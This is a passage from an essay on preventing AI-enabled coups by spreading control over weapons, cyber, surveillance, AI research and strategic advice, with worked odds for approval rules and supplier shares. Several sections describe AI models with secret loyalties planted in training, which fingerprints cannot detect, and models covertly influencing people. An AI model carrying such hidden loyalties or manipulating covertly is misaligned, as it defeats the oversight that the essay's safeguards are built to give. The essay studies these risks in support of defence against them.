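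Tracing would deter some attackers, but its records could also expose a protest organiser. Ball admits that his principles conflict, and he has not yet said which capabilities belong in the restricted category. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies before joining OpenAI. He therefore now works for a company that his principles would have to limit.

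Others worry more about who sets the restrictions. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but objects that a few private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work on the most advanced AI. He doesn't want openness at all costs, and proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete.

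Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that too much state power and too little can both destroy a free society. They build on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A country outside the corridor has either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that suppresses society, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that can't protect people's rights. AI as capable as human experts could push a country out on either side, by giving officials far better surveillance or by giving private groups enough power to overwhelm the state. Digital payments have already had effects in both directions, letting governments trace far more transactions while cryptocurrencies gave people new ways to launder money.

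Bullock and colleagues warn that free institutions do not necessarily enforce themselves. They cite research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, a condition that automation could remove. No one has measured the corridor's width, so a government can't use the framework to decide how many holders to allow. But if state and society have to grow stronger together, keeping the state weak while everyone else's AI improves is no safer than keeping everyone else weak while the state's AI improves.

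### One force under several controllers

After 1688, England strengthened both its army and the limits on it. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the king from keeping a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament also passed a series of Mutiny Acts, each of which gave military discipline a legal basis for only about a year, so the king had to keep asking for new ones. Parliament therefore shared control over the king's army without having regiments of its own.

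Sharing control in this way reduces the risk of misuse. If five holders have separate arsenals and each carries a 1 per cent risk a year, the combined risk is about 5 per cent. If they share one arsenal that works only when two of them agree, two have to go wrong in the same year, and the risk falls to about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the risk from a single holder. The calculation again assumes that the holders' risks are independent, but a forgery good enough to fool one holder might fool all five.

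Sharing control of a capability that can kill many people is better than handing out copies. Wide access makes more sense for capabilities that do little harm or that people need in order to protect themselves. A society could also try to withhold a capability from everyone. Forethought warns that this works only if nobody can get around the restrictions, because anyone who did would have exclusive access.

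### Who should hold what

The table separates the roles of holding, using, vetoing and inspecting each capacity. It starts from Forethought's recommendations in *AI-Enabled Coups*, but the surveillance row and several of the vetoes go beyond them.

| Capacity | Who holds it | Who uses it | Who can veto its use | Who inspects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The armed forces | Several commanders, each with limited force | Other commanders and a court | The legislature and independent testers |
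| Cyber | Defenders of critical systems first, then many more | Security teams | For attacks, a second government body | Several separate monitors |
| Surveillance | A few agencies | Officers with a specific case | A judge | The legislature and an auditor with full logs |
| AI research | Several developers | Staff in different teams | Several people, for large training runs | Outside auditors and evaluators |
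| Strategic advice | The public where possible | Anyone | Nobody, for ordinary uses | Anyone who can read the model's rules |

Forethought wants weapons oversight to depend on what a factory could make, whatever its owner intends. An automated plant that builds delivery drones, for example, would need close inspection if its owner could quickly and discreetly switch it to armed ones. Forethought also says AI companies should not research weapons that could enable a coup without government supervision, and that the government's own work on them should answer to both the executive and the legislature. The United States falls short of this. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons in the country, and that it could be rescinded at any time.

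For cyber capabilities, the order in which actors get access matters most. Forethought would first protect AI developers, the armed forces and the organisations that oversee developers, and then share the capabilities more widely. Someone searching for security flaws to repair could keep one for later use, and a single flaw might be enough for a coup. One safeguard is to monitor every search, and another would be to have an independent team repeat it. A team that finds 90 per cent of all flaws has roughly a 90 per cent chance of finding a hidden one.

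Few agencies should hold surveillance data, and many bodies should be able to inspect how they use it, because a second agency's files do not reduce the power the first gets from its own. Forethought's policy list includes complete logs of how the government uses AI, automatic alerts to a court or congressional committee, and protection for intelligence staff who report abuses to Congress. Agencies could also answer narrow questions without handing over their data, which Bullock and colleagues call structured transparency. For example, a border officer might learn whether a judge has ordered a traveller's arrest without seeing where else the traveller has been. The logs of AI use would also contain sensitive information, so inspectors need limits on what they can copy and keep.

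A small group that controls AI research could build secret loyalties into later systems. Forethought therefore wants employees from several teams, auditors and evaluators to have access to the strongest research models. It also wants large training runs to need more signatures than small ones. No team should get far ahead of the others through a better model or more computing power. Developers should also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places, so that others can check whether anyone has altered the model. But a fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty planted during training. Konwinski's research commons could add inspectors who don't depend on a developer for their salaries or computers.

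Strategic advice covers help with campaigns, negotiations, legal arguments and planning. Forethought sees little risk of catastrophe from sharing it widely, but considerable danger if only a head of state or company executive has it. If a developer can't publicly release a system that gives such advice, then board members, employees, auditors, legislators from several parties and trusted foreign officials should get the same access as the leader.

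Even with equal access, a president's office could afford to run far more copies of the model than an opposition party. Wide access could also fill politics with skilled manipulation. *The Digital Gorilla* treats the power to shape what people believe as separate from physical and economic power, and suggests that in elections and emergencies this power shifts towards whoever best exploits public attention. Forethought's partial answer is to train models never to influence people covertly for someone else's benefit, and to publish the rules models follow.

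### Several suppliers for military AI

Forethought uses "balance of production" for a situation in which so many companies supply autonomous weapons that none could stage a coup with the machines it made. If the suppliers have equal shares, the ratio form of the contest function with a decisiveness of 3 gives a disloyal supplier's machines a 50 per cent chance of beating the others when there are two suppliers, 11 per cent with three, and less than 2 per cent with five. These odds assume that all the loyal machines fight.

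Ordinary purchasing could concentrate capacity again, even if the suppliers use different AI models. If one company's drones are clearly better, generals will want more of them. Once that company has supplied 60 per cent of the machines, it could beat all the others together 77 per cent of the time. To prevent this, a legislature would have to keep paying for worse drones to avoid a danger that no country has yet experienced, which would be hardest to justify during a war.

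### Five commanders and three approvals

Forethought suggests two ways to divide command. In the first, each commander could control only a small group of machines, so a general would still have to work through human subordinates. In the second, a large force could act together only after several people had approved the order. Larger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might also have a veto.

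Suppose there are five commanders, and a president wants the machines to close parliament. Each independent commander has a 10 per cent chance of approving this order, because he is afraid or has been deceived, and a 90 per cent chance of approving a lawful order to defend parliament. A loyalist always does what the president wants. In the table's second and third columns, the commanders share one force, and an order takes effect if three approve it. In the last column, each commander controls a fifth of the machines and the loyalists fight the others, again with a decisiveness of 3.

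| Loyalists | Order to close parliament passes | Order to defend parliament passes | Loyalists win with separate commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 99% | No fight |
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 2% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 77% |

Replacing two commanders makes the president's unlawful order about thirty times as likely to pass, even though his loyalists are still a minority. He now has to win over only one of the other three. If he could try again every month with the same odds, he would have about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding within a year. A refused order should therefore go straight to the legislature, so that he can't keep trying quietly.

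Raising the requirement to four approvals would cut his chance to about 3 per cent, but the two loyalists could then block any order to defend parliament. A better rule would count an empty seat as a refusal and let only the legislature fill it. A president who dismissed two commanders would then need approval from all three who remained, and his chance would fall to 0.1 per cent. An order to defend parliament would still pass 73 per cent of the time. The rule would also have to cover temporary appointments, or he could fill the seats indefinitely with acting commanders.

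Separate commands fail more gradually, since a president with three loyalists still loses nearly a quarter of the time. But defeating him means a battle between parts of the same army, a danger rulers have often created by dividing their forces. Requiring approvals from a shared command avoids that battle but fails suddenly once a majority has changed sides.

### Better tools for legislatures and courts

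If only the executive branch automates, legislators and judges will struggle to follow what it does. Forethought recommends giving them training, AI tools built for their work and technical staff, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until lawmakers cut its funding in 1995. Forethought also notes that a recent executive order gives parts of the US government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If capability doubles every four months, a 30-day lead gives an advantage of about 1.2 times, so the delay alone matters less than differences in data and computing power.

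A congressional committee with an excellent AI model can't analyse records it has never seen. The model's developer may not have the records either, because government contracts often forbid developers to keep any data. Courts also usually have to wait for someone to sue. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was watching them. In such a case, automatic reports to a court would help far more than a better research tool for the judge.

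Software also cannot make legislators want to restrain a president from their own party. But it may make restraint easier for those who do, since a few members with good tools and full logs could do work that once required a large investigative staff.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Advocates of law-following AI want government AI systems to obey the law even when their instructions conflict with it. Ideally, this would replace the check that soldiers and officials once provided by refusing illegal orders. Forethought's policy list leaves open which laws the systems should follow, how they should judge whether an action is likely to be illegal, and where the law should require such systems.

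Choosing the laws is hard because many of them rely on discretion in enforcement. Bullock and colleagues describe how, in 2022, the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, and police rarely fine them. A police force of machines that enforced every law to the letter would be lawful but could be oppressive to live under.

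Someone also has to settle what an unclear law means. Forethought considers three methods, each with its own danger:

- The system follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, which gives the authors too much power if no one else knows what they intended.
- The system predicts how a committee, such as a court, would rule, so a committee that claimed absolute power would have an army to enforce its claim.
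- The system makes its own reasonable reading of the text, and might accept a loophole that no human would.

Forethought thinks it more promising to have the system predict what a committee would decide in good faith, but admits this is harder to define. It most firmly advises testing systems on a huge number of unusual cases, including absurd ones, before anyone deploys them.

Testing would not help if the law changed. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The government had already arrested many opposition deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers surrounded the hall during the vote. A machine trained to obey current law might have treated the vote as invalid, or it might have enforced the cabinet's decrees for the next twelve years.

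Forethought more tentatively suggests a simpler rule, which would forbid AI weapons from firing on the country's own citizens and leave the human army to deal with any human uprising. A machine could apply this rule without interpreting a constitution, but it would still have to tell citizens from foreigners, and it could still trap a crowd without firing. The rule would also stop the machines from shooting at human soldiers who were storming parliament.

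Forethought also proposes a remote off switch that doesn't depend on the AI system's own judgement. This would help against machines with secret loyalties. But whoever controlled the switch could disable the defenders too, so using it should require several people to agree.

Even a well-designed system might be abandoned after its first serious mistake. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to set exam grades and dropped it within days, after protests that it had marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. *The Digital Gorilla* cites this to show that an AI system's authority is fragile, because the system can't explain itself or promise reform. If a military AI wrongly refused an order and soldiers died, voters might support a leader who promised machines that always obey.

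### Who keeps the distribution in place

If one body could enforce the distribution of capacity by itself, nobody could make that body keep the rules. The holders therefore have to enforce the distribution on one another, and each has to expect to be worse off if it breaks the rules.

For example, a holder might gain 10 a year from the balance, 30 from a successful takeover and nothing from a failed one. It should attempt a takeover once its chance of success passes one third. At a decisiveness of 3, it reaches that point with only 79 per cent of the opposing coalition's strength. If it lost 10 from a failed takeover, it would wait until the two sides were equally strong. If it also gained 20 a year from the balance instead of 10, it would need to be about 44 per cent stronger than the coalition.

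Punishing failure and rewarding restraint therefore make a balance last longer, but perhaps not by much. If one holder's capacity doubled every four months while the others' stayed the same, it would grow from 79 to 144 per cent of the coalition's strength in about three and a half months. After that, the balance would last only if other holders had slowed its growth or caught up.

In Rome, such an arrangement lasted about three centuries. The Romans appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and the dictators gave up their powers. The rule held while no dictator had an army that would follow him against the state. In 88 BCE the general Sulla marched on the city with soldiers who depended on him for their rewards, and six years later he became dictator with no time limit. Machines loyal to a single person could give a modern leader an army like Sulla's without the need to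 reward it.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but gives several reasons why they might still work. Some are hard for one side to remove alone, and removing others would hurt powerful people, who might resist. Many leaders might seize power only if it were easy, so safeguards could prevent most attempts even if a determined plotter could defeat them. And as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to take over, everyone has an interest in making a takeover impossible.

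Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Forethought cites contracts as an example of a safeguard that a government can't change alone, but when Anthropic refused to change its terms, the Pentagon bought from competitors. The argument about opportunity is stronger because it requires only that safeguards make a takeover harder. The shared interest in preventing a takeover is probably greatest now and will weaken as it becomes clear who is ahead, which is a reason to write the rules early.

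Emergencies make any distribution of capacity harder to maintain. According to *The Digital Gorilla*, crises lead states to consolidate coercive power, which risks social fragmentation or a backlash against automation. A time limit on emergency powers helps only if someone can enforce it, and after a crisis the leader may be the only person with enough force to do so.

The Mutiny Acts made the king's authority lapse unless Parliament renewed it, so his opponents could win by doing nothing. A legislature could copy this by running military AI on chips whose authorisation expires every few months unless renewed with the legislature's cryptographic key. A president who wanted to rule alone would then have to obtain the key or find engineers able to break the lock. But a deadlocked legislature, or a foreign spy who stole its key, could disarm the country during a war. Letting the court and most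 of the commanders jointly grant a short extension would reduce that danger, provided the president had not appointed them all.
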